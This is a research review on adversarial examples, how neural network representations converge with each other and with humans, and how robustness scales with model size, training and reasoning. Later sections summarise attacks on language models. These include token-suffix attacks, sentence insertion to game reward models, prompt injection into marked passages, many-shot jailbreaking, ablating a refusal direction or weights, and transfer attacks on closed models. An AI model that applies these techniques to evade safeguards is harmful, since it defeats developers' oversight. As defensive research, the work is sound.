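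Ordinary training does little to exclude those images. A standard classifier has no "none of these" category, so it must divide a total probability of 1 among its categories even for pure noise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out that such classifiers learn to distinguish objects from one another but not from everything else. They therefore tested robust networks on images that contain object-like shapes.

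One experiment used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two labels. On pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The majority answer of other people matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design didn't guarantee this result, because in a simulation where people's answers followed one of the classifiers, that classifier matched them about 86% of the time.

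Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks with higher robust accuracy agreed with people no more often than the rest. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of the training photographs, so it does not directly teach the network where a category should end further out.

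A network can therefore lose its nearby errors while its category still differs greatly from the human one. Its category might also move closer to the human one while the nearby errors remain. To test this, someone could train a network to answer "none of these" to noise, without training it on attacked photographs. This would remove most of the samples that Salvatore and colleagues collected. If the network's robust accuracy rose substantially, the extent of the categories would be a cause of adversarial examples. If it stayed near zero, the position of the boundaries near real photographs would be what matters, and the noise images would be a side effect.

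## Do representations become more alike, and more human, as models grow?

If stronger networks form clearer and more human concepts, their representations should become more like one another's and more like people's. If they mainly learn predictive patterns that people don't use, their representations might still become more alike, because networks trained on similar data would find the same patterns, but we would have no particular reason to expect them to become more human. Superposition and overextended categories are compatible with either outcome. Similarity to people is therefore more informative than similarity between networks, though researchers have argued more about the latter.

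### Two ways to compare representations

Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same items and checking whether the items that one treats as similar are also treated as similar by the other. They can't compare the representations dimension by dimension, because the networks often have different numbers of dimensions and no dimension of one has a fixed counterpart in the other.

One measure uses mutual nearest neighbours. For each of n items, researchers list the k items that each network places closest to it. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists:

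score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for item i. The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items instead of only the closest ones. For each network, researchers subtract the average representation from all the others and then record the inner product of every pair in a table. The inner product is large when two items lie far from the average in the same direction. If K and L are the two tables,

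CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

They can disagree completely. Suppose two networks each represent six pictures as points on a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

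In both networks, the cat is closest to the dog, the car to the truck and the apple to the pear, so with k = 1 the neighbour score is a perfect 1. CKA is only 0.25, because the vehicles are in the middle in network A and the fruit is in the middle in network B. CKA can also exceed 0.99 while the neighbour score is 0, if two other networks both place animals far from vehicles but differ in which animals are nearest each other and which vehicles are.

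### Stronger models and shared neighbours

In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models with different designs, training methods and data. They gave the models photographs of places, found the ten photographs each model represented as most similar to a given one, and measured how much these sets overlapped between models. When they grouped the models by how well they did on a varied set of visual tasks, the strong models had representations more like one another's than the weak models did.

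Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models by giving 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to the image models and their captions to the language models. The highest similarity score was 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Language models that were more similar to an image model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions together, scored higher than other image models, but lost some of this similarity after further training to sort pictures into ImageNet categories. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement plus noise.

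Their first attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend towards alignment, even between models of the same kind. They preferred comparing nearest neighbours partly because the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### Similarity by chance

A high score can also come from the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

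The first is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. Unrelated representations have some CKA by chance, and the amount grows with width relative to the number of items. With 1,024 items, two sets of noise score about 0.11 if they have 128 dimensions each and about 0.5 if they have 1,024. The neighbour score's chance level is about k/n and doesn't depend on width.

The second is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer one give 288 pairs. Deeper networks give more pairs, so the best score will be higher by luck alone.

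To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recomputed the best match many times. They took the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed as a threshold τ, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence that their overall arrangements of items are converging. The models also didn't agree on the exact distances between neighbours.

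### Does the correction remove a real trend?

A reply from October 2026 disputes part of this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating the best match over all layers can hide real convergence. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, because it depends on how many directions a layer's activity spreads over, as measured by the participation ratio (PR) from the previous section:

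chance CKA = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1)

The threshold τ is close to the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if the best real match is between two other layers.

For example, suppose a small model's best match is 0.30 and a large model's is 0.40, while the highest chance level is 0.10 for the small model and 0.30 for the large one. The calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.14, although the real match improved. If the best-matching layers had a chance level of 0.10 in both models, the score would have risen from 0.22 to 0.33 when calibrated on those layers alone.

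The team tested this on four families of language models. A trend of 1 in the table means that similarity to image models always rises with the language model's size, and −1 means that it always falls:

| Language models | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

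The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the highest chance level. But when the team calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its original direction in all four families.

That doesn't establish global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating every pair of layers separately before choosing the best pair also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, a result Shi, Han and colleagues had not predicted. The results also depend on whether researchers cap extreme values in the representations before comparing them, as they normally do. Without the cap, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the networks changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. So even the trend in shared neighbours, which both teams accept, can depend on choices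 that have little to do with concepts.

### Which items are related, and how closely

CKA differs from the neighbour score in two ways. It covers the whole set of items, not just close ones, and it depends on the distances between items, not just on which are closest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these differences with a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. This overlap generally rose with model size, even after calibration.

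They then gave less credit for shared neighbours and links whose distances differed between the networks. When a 10% difference in distance removed about 60% of the credit, only 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. When a 1% difference removed about as much, less than 6% of either score remained. The trend with model size also became flatter as the rule became stricter. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

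The global half of that conclusion is weak. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score, which would explain why the two had a correlation of 0.97 in the data from You and colleagues. The distinction between relations and distances is better supported, since Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern among close neighbours.

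### Broad categories and fine detail

The set of 1,024 pictures is also small. If it contains only a few cars, any two networks that recognise cars will pick the same neighbours for each of them. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. In a set that large, the image model's closest match to a car might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

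With ten neighbours, the score for one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the set grew. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Agreement between image and language models stayed stable only when each list of neighbours covered a fixed 1% of the set. Image and language models therefore matched on broad categories but mostly differed on finer similarities.

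Shi, Han and colleagues point out that part of this drop is expected. An item's ten nearest neighbours out of a million are much closer to it than its ten nearest out of a thousand, so the test becomes stricter as the set grows. But the size of the drop depends on which models are compared. When they went from 256 pictures to 16,384, the score for an image model paired with a language model fell to about a tenth of its original value. The score for pairs of image models fell to roughly two fifths, and the score for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly changed.

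Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued in newer language models, using 55 models in all. The newer models scored higher than the old ones on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but did not become correspondingly more similar to image models. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. Longer captions increased the similarity only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap.

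The evidence for convergence is better among image models. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced each model's representations to 300 dimensions, which limits the effect of width, and tested how well one model's representations could predict another's. The representations of models with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted each other better. But image models share much of their training data and many of their tasks, so both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the view of Ilyas and colleagues can explain this result.

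### Shape and shared mistakes

Comparing models with people's judgements can help decide between those explanations, and one result favours human-like concepts. Language models learn from text which colours are similar. An earlier study found that these similarities closely match human colour perception and that the match improves with model size. Huh and colleagues reproduced the close match.

A standard benchmark for object recognition has 17 sets of pictures, including noisy photographs, silhouettes, sketches and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture that Geirhos and colleagues introduced. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose among 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

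Error consistency measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same pictures. It corrects for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two observers are each right on 80% of the pictures, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If the actual figure is 84%, κ is 0.5.

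Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report these scores for people, for ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion weights, for a large version of CLIP, and for Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier:

| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
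| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| CLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

These models are much closer to people in shape bias than the 2015 ResNet-50, which classified images by shape only 22% of the time. ViT-22B and CLIP are also more accurate than people on these pictures, but their mistakes are still quite different from people's. ViT-22B has a much higher shape bias than CLIP but slightly lower error consistency with people, so a strong shape bias doesn't guarantee human-like mistakes.

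### The effect of blurring

Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, and Wolff and colleagues found that this could explain why it was more human-like than ordinary classifiers. Their explanation is simpler than an earlier suggestion that Imagen was more human-like because it had learned to generate pictures, whereas ordinary classifiers learn only to tell categories apart. When they shrank or blurred the pictures for CLIP, without retraining it, CLIP came closer to people than Imagen had. Blurring raised CLIP's shape bias from 60% to 96% and narrowed its gap with people in error consistency from 0.15 to 0.06. Most of the other models they tested also became more human-like.

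The human eye also blurs its input, and early visual processing removes more detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. The blur that worked best for CLIP was close to the one that best approximates human sensitivity to detail when a picture is shown for 0.2 seconds. This match applies only to a quick glance, because with more time people would see more detail and make fewer mistakes.

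The result supports the view that networks use information people don't, since fine detail raised CLIP's accuracy from 72% to 78% and made its mistakes less like people's. But the result also suggests that part of the difference between CLIP and people is in what they can see rather than in their concepts. Blurring changed only CLIP's input, so CLIP could already classify objects by shape.

Greater accuracy can lower error consistency. A model that never made a mistake would have a κ of 0 with people, because it would share none of their errors. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. So as models become more accurate than people, a low score is weaker evidence that they have the wrong concepts.

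### Easy and hard pictures

Averaging over all distortions can also hide differences between models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used the same human data but grouped the distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy, leaving out pictures that people could no longer recognise. It measured error consistency and how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer.

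On mildly distorted pictures, the mistakes of convolutional networks were more like people's than those of vision transformers, although the transformers were typically more accurate on clear pictures. On severely distorted pictures, the transformers' mistakes were more like people's. Models trained on both pictures and text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently similar to people. A newer design or higher accuracy on clear pictures was therefore not enough to make a model's mistakes more human.

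No model in the study agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues note that one person's mistake on a distorted picture predicted another person's answer better than it predicted any model's. They tested mostly older models and did not use the blur that helped CLIP.

### Similarity to brain activity

Models can also resemble people internally. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from the idea that networks and brains are approaching the same representation of the world. Models should match brain recordings better if they are larger, train on more kinds of tasks, or learn from several kinds of data, such as text and pictures.

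Yu and colleagues found a similar trend with task performance in image models. They used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to record people as they looked at thousands of photographs. They gave the same photographs to the models and fitted a linear formula to predict the activity at each point in the brain from a model's representation. They then tested the formulas on other photographs.

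Repeated recordings of the same person's brain vary, which limits how well any model can predict them. In higher visual areas, the median model reached up to about 60% of that limit. Models that did better on ImageNet matched the brain better and were more similar to the best-performing model.

But the fitted formula can give a lot of weight to features that hardly affect the model's own answers. A good match therefore means that the model's representation contains information also present in brain activity, but the model may not use that information to recognise a cat. This may be why the results for brain activity look more favourable than those for mistakes.

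Yu and colleagues also estimated how many directions each picture's closest neighbours spread out along in the model's representation. This local dimension was lower in models that had more weights or more training data, and in models that matched the brain better. Fort and colleagues found in 2022 that stronger networks have categories with more dimensions, but the two results are compatible because Fort and colleagues measured those categories in the space of possible images, not inside the network.

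### Are larger models easier to read?

Olah's curve is about whether people can understand a model's concepts, which similarity scores don't measure. Rotating a network's representations keeps every distance and inner product the same, so the original and rotated versions have a neighbour score and a CKA of 1. But each unit of the rotated version mixes many units of the original, so if one unit responded only to wheels before, there may be none that does afterwards. Two networks can therefore have equivalent representations even if people can interpret the units of only one.

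The most direct test of Olah's claim is still a 2023 experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in which people found the units of larger or more accurate image models no easier to interpret. Together with the results of Yu and colleagues, this suggests that image models can become more alike and more brain-like without their units becoming easier to interpret.

There is some evidence that networks share concepts at the level of individual units. Huh and colleagues cite work by Dravid and others, who found units that respond to the same visual pattern in a range of image models. We would expect this if certain concepts are useful to many networks, but it doesn't show whether such units become more common or easier to interpret as models grow. The 2023 experiment also covered only image models, so it can't settle Nanda's doubt about whether language models follow the curve.

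### What ordinary inputs leave out

All these measurements depend on the inputs that researchers choose. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that a representation depends on both the model and the data it is given, so the model alone is unlikely to explain how similar two representations are. Nobody altered the Wikipedia pictures, the brain-scan photographs or even the distorted pictures to fool a particular network.

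Suppose two networks arrange 1,024 ordinary pictures identically. An attacker then alters a picture of a cat so that one network places it among the trucks while the other still places it among the cats. The altered picture isn't in the set, so both similarity scores are still 1, and adding it would hardly change an average over a thousand pictures. Likewise, a network and a person could make the same mistakes on every ordinary photograph and still respond differently to an altered one.

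Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. A unit that responds to cats and to certain pictures of noise could represent "cat" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "cat or that kind of noise" and always be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how representations vary together can't distinguish these two possibilities. If the test set contains only ordinary photographs, the scores would be exactly the same under both.

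## Does resistance to attack grow with strength?

Similarity scores don't show whether stronger models resist attacks better. A more direct test is to attack models of different strengths and count how often each one fails. The result depends on where the strength comes from. A larger model might resist attacks better without special training, or size might help only if developers also train the model on attacks. A model might also do better if it reasons for longer before it answers.

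### Larger image models without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report an encouraging result for size. They tested 36 image models, with 20 million to 2.9 billion weights, on six kinds of altered picture. The average attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights:

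attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of weights)

The formula gives 42% for ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million weights, and 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion. The measured rates were close to 50% and 10.3%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

Larger models usually learn from more pictures too, so the team fitted both at once to separate their effects. A tenfold increase in weights was associated with a gain of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in pictures with a gain of only 0.5. The DINOv2 results also suggest that size matters, because the four models learned from the same 142 million selected pictures and the larger ones were harder to fool.

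The alterations were random shifts in colour, contrast or brightness, two types of geometric mask over the picture, manipulated objects, ordinary corruptions, and artistic renditions. Most of this has little to do with adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nobody searched for the change that would harm each model's performance most. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

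The trend probably does not carry over to such attacks. Extended as a straight line, it would reach zero at about 35 billion weights, but *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found large drops in accuracy in two bigger models. It tested them on 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 per colour value. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which has 90 billion weights, scored 63.5% on the original photographs and 27.0% on the altered ones, while Qwen-2.5-VL-72B fell from 57.0% to 13.0%. The photographs had been altered to fool other models, so an attack aimed at these two would probably reduce their accuracy even further.

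Training on an alteration can make up for a lack of size. Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to sort masked pictures into ten categories, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% even with the heaviest mask. A ResNet-50 with extra training on masked pictures came about as close to people as a DINOv2 model with more than three times as many weights. The extra training also helped with masks of other shapes and angles, but not with masks in new colours.

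### Larger language models without adversarial training

An attacker can't change a word by a small percentage, so attacks on text insert or replace whole tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tried such attacks on models of different sizes. Most of their results come from ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. All ten learned from the same text, so differences between them should come from size, not data.

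The team turned each model into a classifier for six tasks, including recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and checking whether the first of two words was longer. The main attack added ten tokens to the end of each text. It started with arbitrary tokens, then repeatedly used the gradient to shortlist replacements and kept the best one. The correct answer didn't change, since a spam email is still spam with ten odd tokens at the end. The team counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

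On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, an increase from 124 million to 6.7 billion weights made the attack more successful. On word lengths, the largest model was more accurate than the smallest on ordinary texts (about 96% against 88%) but no harder to fool. In Qwen2.5, a newer family tested up to 14 billion weights, larger models resisted the attack somewhat better on film reviews but not on spam.

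This is evidence against the idea that size alone gives a model concepts that withstand attack. Even the smallest Pythia model classified about 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so the concept of spam was not too difficult for small models. If larger models have a clearer concept of spam, it didn't protect them from attack.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports an attack that worked more often on larger models. It targeted reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. The attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score went up. It worked 0.46% of the time on a model with 1 billion weights, 0.56% with 3 billion and 2.01% with 8 billion. These rates are low, and three models from one family are weak evidence of a trend.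 Three other attacks edited bad answers to make them outscore good ones. The 3-billion model resisted all three best, and the 8-billion model was about as vulnerable as the 1-billion one.

Greater ability can also help attackers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews a study in which attackers filled a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. Larger models needed fewer examples before they copied it, presumably because they are better at learning from a prompt. Another study in the review compared models with 2.7 to 52 billion weights and found that larger models were harder to attack only among those trained on human feedback.

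### Size combined with adversarial training

Like human feedback, adversarial training can make a model more resistant to attacks. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach the same level of resistance. But each of their rounds took so much more computation that protecting them took more overall.

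Canale put a number on that cost by reanalysing the data for eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion weights. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% on the spam task, and the computation needed to reach it grew as

defence computation ∝ (number of weights)^0.60

A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computation (10^0.60 ≈ 4, 95% interval roughly 2.6 to 6). It needed only about 38% as many examples, but each one took about ten times as much computation to process.

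Defending these models takes more computation as they get larger, but the amount grows more slowly than the computation for their original training, which is proportional to their size. Adversarial training took about 0.3% as much computation as the original training for the smallest model and about 0.03% for the largest.

The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49. All of these figures may be too low because Howe and colleagues changed the training schedule with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, and the largest for five rounds against attacks that strengthened quickly. The slow schedule probably inflated the compute needed for small models. In a separate fit to just the four smallest models, which shared one schedule, Canale got an exponent of 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show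 whether the schedule matters.

Attackers can use more computation too. Howe and colleagues found that when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained an advantage at every model size tested. But that advantage shrank as models grew, and if the trend continued, a large enough model would take more computation to attack than to defend.

A model can look robust because the attacker stopped searching too early. Tamber and colleagues trained a search model to resist small edits to characters and words. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time with a modest search for harmful edits, but 78% of the time when the attacker could try up to sixteen times as many candidates. A comparison between small and large models can mislead in the same way if attacks on the larger ones just need a longer search.

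Adversarial training also taught the Pythia models less about spam than their scores suggest. Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacks that added tokens to the end of a text, then tested them with the tokens in other places. When the tokens were 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones lost more of it. When the tokens came at the start, no model resisted well. A model that had learned what makes an email spam shouldn't depend so much on where the added tokens are, so the training probably taught the models, in part, to discount the end of the text.

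Tamber and colleagues found similar gaps between kinds of attack. Without adversarial training, inserting an unrelated sentence fooled their own reward model 2.33% of the time. Training it to resist token replacements lowered this only to 2.04%, whereas training it on inserted sentences lowered it to 0.03%.

### Robust accuracy on RobustBench

For image classifiers, the RobustBench ranking shows progress more clearly because it tests every network with the same strong attacks. It uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. One of them needs no gradient, which matters because some defences only hide the gradient, and this defeats many attacks without making the network more reliable. The attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, since a network might withstand AutoAttack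 but fail against one of these.

Reznik and colleagues give AutoAttack results on 1,000 pictures for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the larger two of which are in the ranking:

| Network | Weights | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
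| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Robust accuracy differs more between these networks than ordinary accuracy does. Under attack, ResNet-101 kept about 59% of its correct answers and Swin-L about 78%. Size could explain this difference, but so could the networks' different designs and ResNet-101's shorter training schedule. An effect of size would fit the results for text, where adversarial training was more effective per example in larger models.

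Robust accuracy is still far from perfect, even on easy tasks. The best of the 18 networks Salvatore and colleagues examined reached only 71.07% on CIFAR-10. People have little trouble with most of the pictures the network gets wrong.

In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and others studied how much further the usual methods could go. According to a summary by Zimmerli and colleagues, Bartoldson's team trained networks of various sizes on large sets of artificial CIFAR-10 pictures. Robust accuracy rose with the size of both the network and the dataset, but was projected to level off near 90%, well above what the best networks have reached. Part of the reason for this limit is that some attacked pictures also fool people, so it is no longer clear that the network's answer is wrong. Better artificial pictures made training more efficient, but McDonald and colleagues, whose project Bartoldson led, cite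 the work as a sign that simply scaling up adversarial training is highly inefficient.

### Longer reasoning before an answer

A model can also use more computation when it answers. McDonald and colleagues describe a January 2025 study in which OpenAI researchers gave language models more time to reason while under attack. In one test, the model had instructions to ignore a marked passage, and the attacker wrote text inside it to make the model disobey. Longer reasoning pushed the success rate of several such attacks towards zero. The model's weights did not change, so it must already have been able to follow the instruction but had not done so reliably.

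Longer reasoning helped much less with images. The OpenAI team used the same 200 altered photographs that fooled Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, and even the most reasoning they tried lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%.

McDonald and colleagues propose an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It predicts that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. Reasoning starts from the model's representation of the picture, and if the attack has corrupted that representation, more reasoning may only build on the mistake.

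One test used an altered photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, and two versions of a 20-billion-weight reasoning model. In one version, the part that processes images had adversarial training. That version's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The ordinary version's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and concluded that it was absent, and its answer was wrong. Across the photographs, thousands of tokens of reasoning improved robustness significantly only in the version with adversarial training.

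The team also compared direct answers with answers after written reasoning in five other models:

| Model | Adversarial training | Ordinary photographs, direct | Ordinary photographs, after reasoning | Altered photographs, direct | Altered photographs, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
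| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The LLaVA models chose among 30 labels and the two large models among 1,000, so their scores are not directly comparable. On altered photographs, reasoning gave a statistically significant improvement only in the two models with adversarial training, as the hypothesis predicts.

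But the simpler explanation for these numbers seems to be that adversarial training removed most of the damage, and reasoning then helped as it would with any picture. In the two adversarially trained models, reasoning added about as much accuracy on altered photographs as on ordinary ones. It did not noticeably narrow the accuracy gap between the two kinds of photograph in any of the five models, and in LLaVA-v1.5 the gap grew from 31.5 to 37.5 points.

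Another experiment gives better evidence that extra computation can make an attack itself harder. An attacker with full access to the model altered a picture to force a wrong answer about an object's colour, shape or texture. As a defence, the team repeated a correct description of the object in the prompt, which gives the model more text to process but isn't reasoning in the usual sense. With a very large attack budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 25 to 63 in the heavily trained model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 in LLaVA-v1.5. The lightly trained model benefited more at a budget of 16/255, where the average rose from 19 to 27.

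The successful attacks also looked different. Noise that left a football looking round was enough to make LLaVA-v1.5 call it a cube. To fool the heavily trained model, the attack had to give the ball a cube-like shape, and the shape became even more convincing when the prompt included the correct description. One would expect an attacker to need this kind of change against a model with a good concept of a cube, but it was adversarial training that made the change necessary.

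### Are more human-like vision models harder to fool?

If adversarial examples came mainly from a mismatch between a network's concepts and ours, networks that resemble people more closely should resist attacks better. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 image models. They used 106 benchmarks to measure how well each model matched primate brain recordings, matched human behaviour, and performed tasks such as recognising low-contrast pictures. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack at budgets of only 0.25/255 to 1/255, because at the usual budgets many models would have scored about 0% and been impossible to compare.

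Average similarity to brain recordings and human behaviour was a poor predictor of robustness. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest attack budget and had no statistically significant relationship with robust accuracy at the other two. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the larger budgets.

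Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better. These included tests with conflicting shapes and textures, like the cat with elephant skin that Geirhos and colleagues used. Models that chose the shape more often were also more robust. Hoak and colleagues sometimes describe this as a preference for texture, but the benchmarks they name give higher scores for choosing the shape. This correlation doesn't show whether attention to shape makes a network robust, since adversarial training, for instance, could increase both.

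The team had to leave out seven networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. AutoAttack couldn't run on them properly because that stage altered or hid the gradient its attacks needed. Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers overestimated the robustness of these networks for the same reason. If so, imitating the visual cortex may not have made the networks harder to fool.

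The adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues tested don't support the idea either, since higher robust accuracy didn't bring closer agreement with people.

### Refusals and the concept of harm

People who attack chatbots usually want to get past a refusal, not cause a wrong label. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system. In the same report, scores on a standard test of ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, adds in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that more capable models did slightly better, but credits most of the progress to developers' work on safeguards.

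These results are weak evidence about whether a chatbot has a concept of harm. An image classifier applies its concept of a dog when it outputs the label "dog", so a wrong label is at least some evidence about the concept. To refuse a harmful request, a chatbot has to recognise that the request is harmful and then decline it. An attack can disrupt either step, so a chatbot that complies may still have recognised the harm.

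There is evidence that one of the two steps can fail without the other. Canale cites research in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled refusal. In another study, removing about 3% of the weights made a model unsafe with little loss of its other abilities. Neither result proves that the concept of harm remained intact, but both suggest that developers can add or remove refusals without changing most of what a model has learned. Some systems also use a separate program to screen requests and answers, and a failure of that program is not evidence about the chatbot's concepts.

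For the same reason, a refusal doesn't prove that the model understands harm, since it could refuse every request that contains certain words. A better test is to ask the model whether a request is harmful, in both its plain and disguised form. Researchers could also look for an internal variable that tracks harm and check whether it is active when the model complies. If it is, the model probably detected the harm and the attack disrupted only the refusal. Otherwise, the attack probably prevented the model from detecting the harm.

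## Why one altered image fools many different models

Most companies keep the weights of their best models secret, but attacks transfer between models, so an attacker can alter a picture to fool a model with public weights and then try it on a closed one. If the closed model makes the same mistake, the two models must have something in common, and there are several possible explanations of what they share.

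### Attacks on current multimodal models

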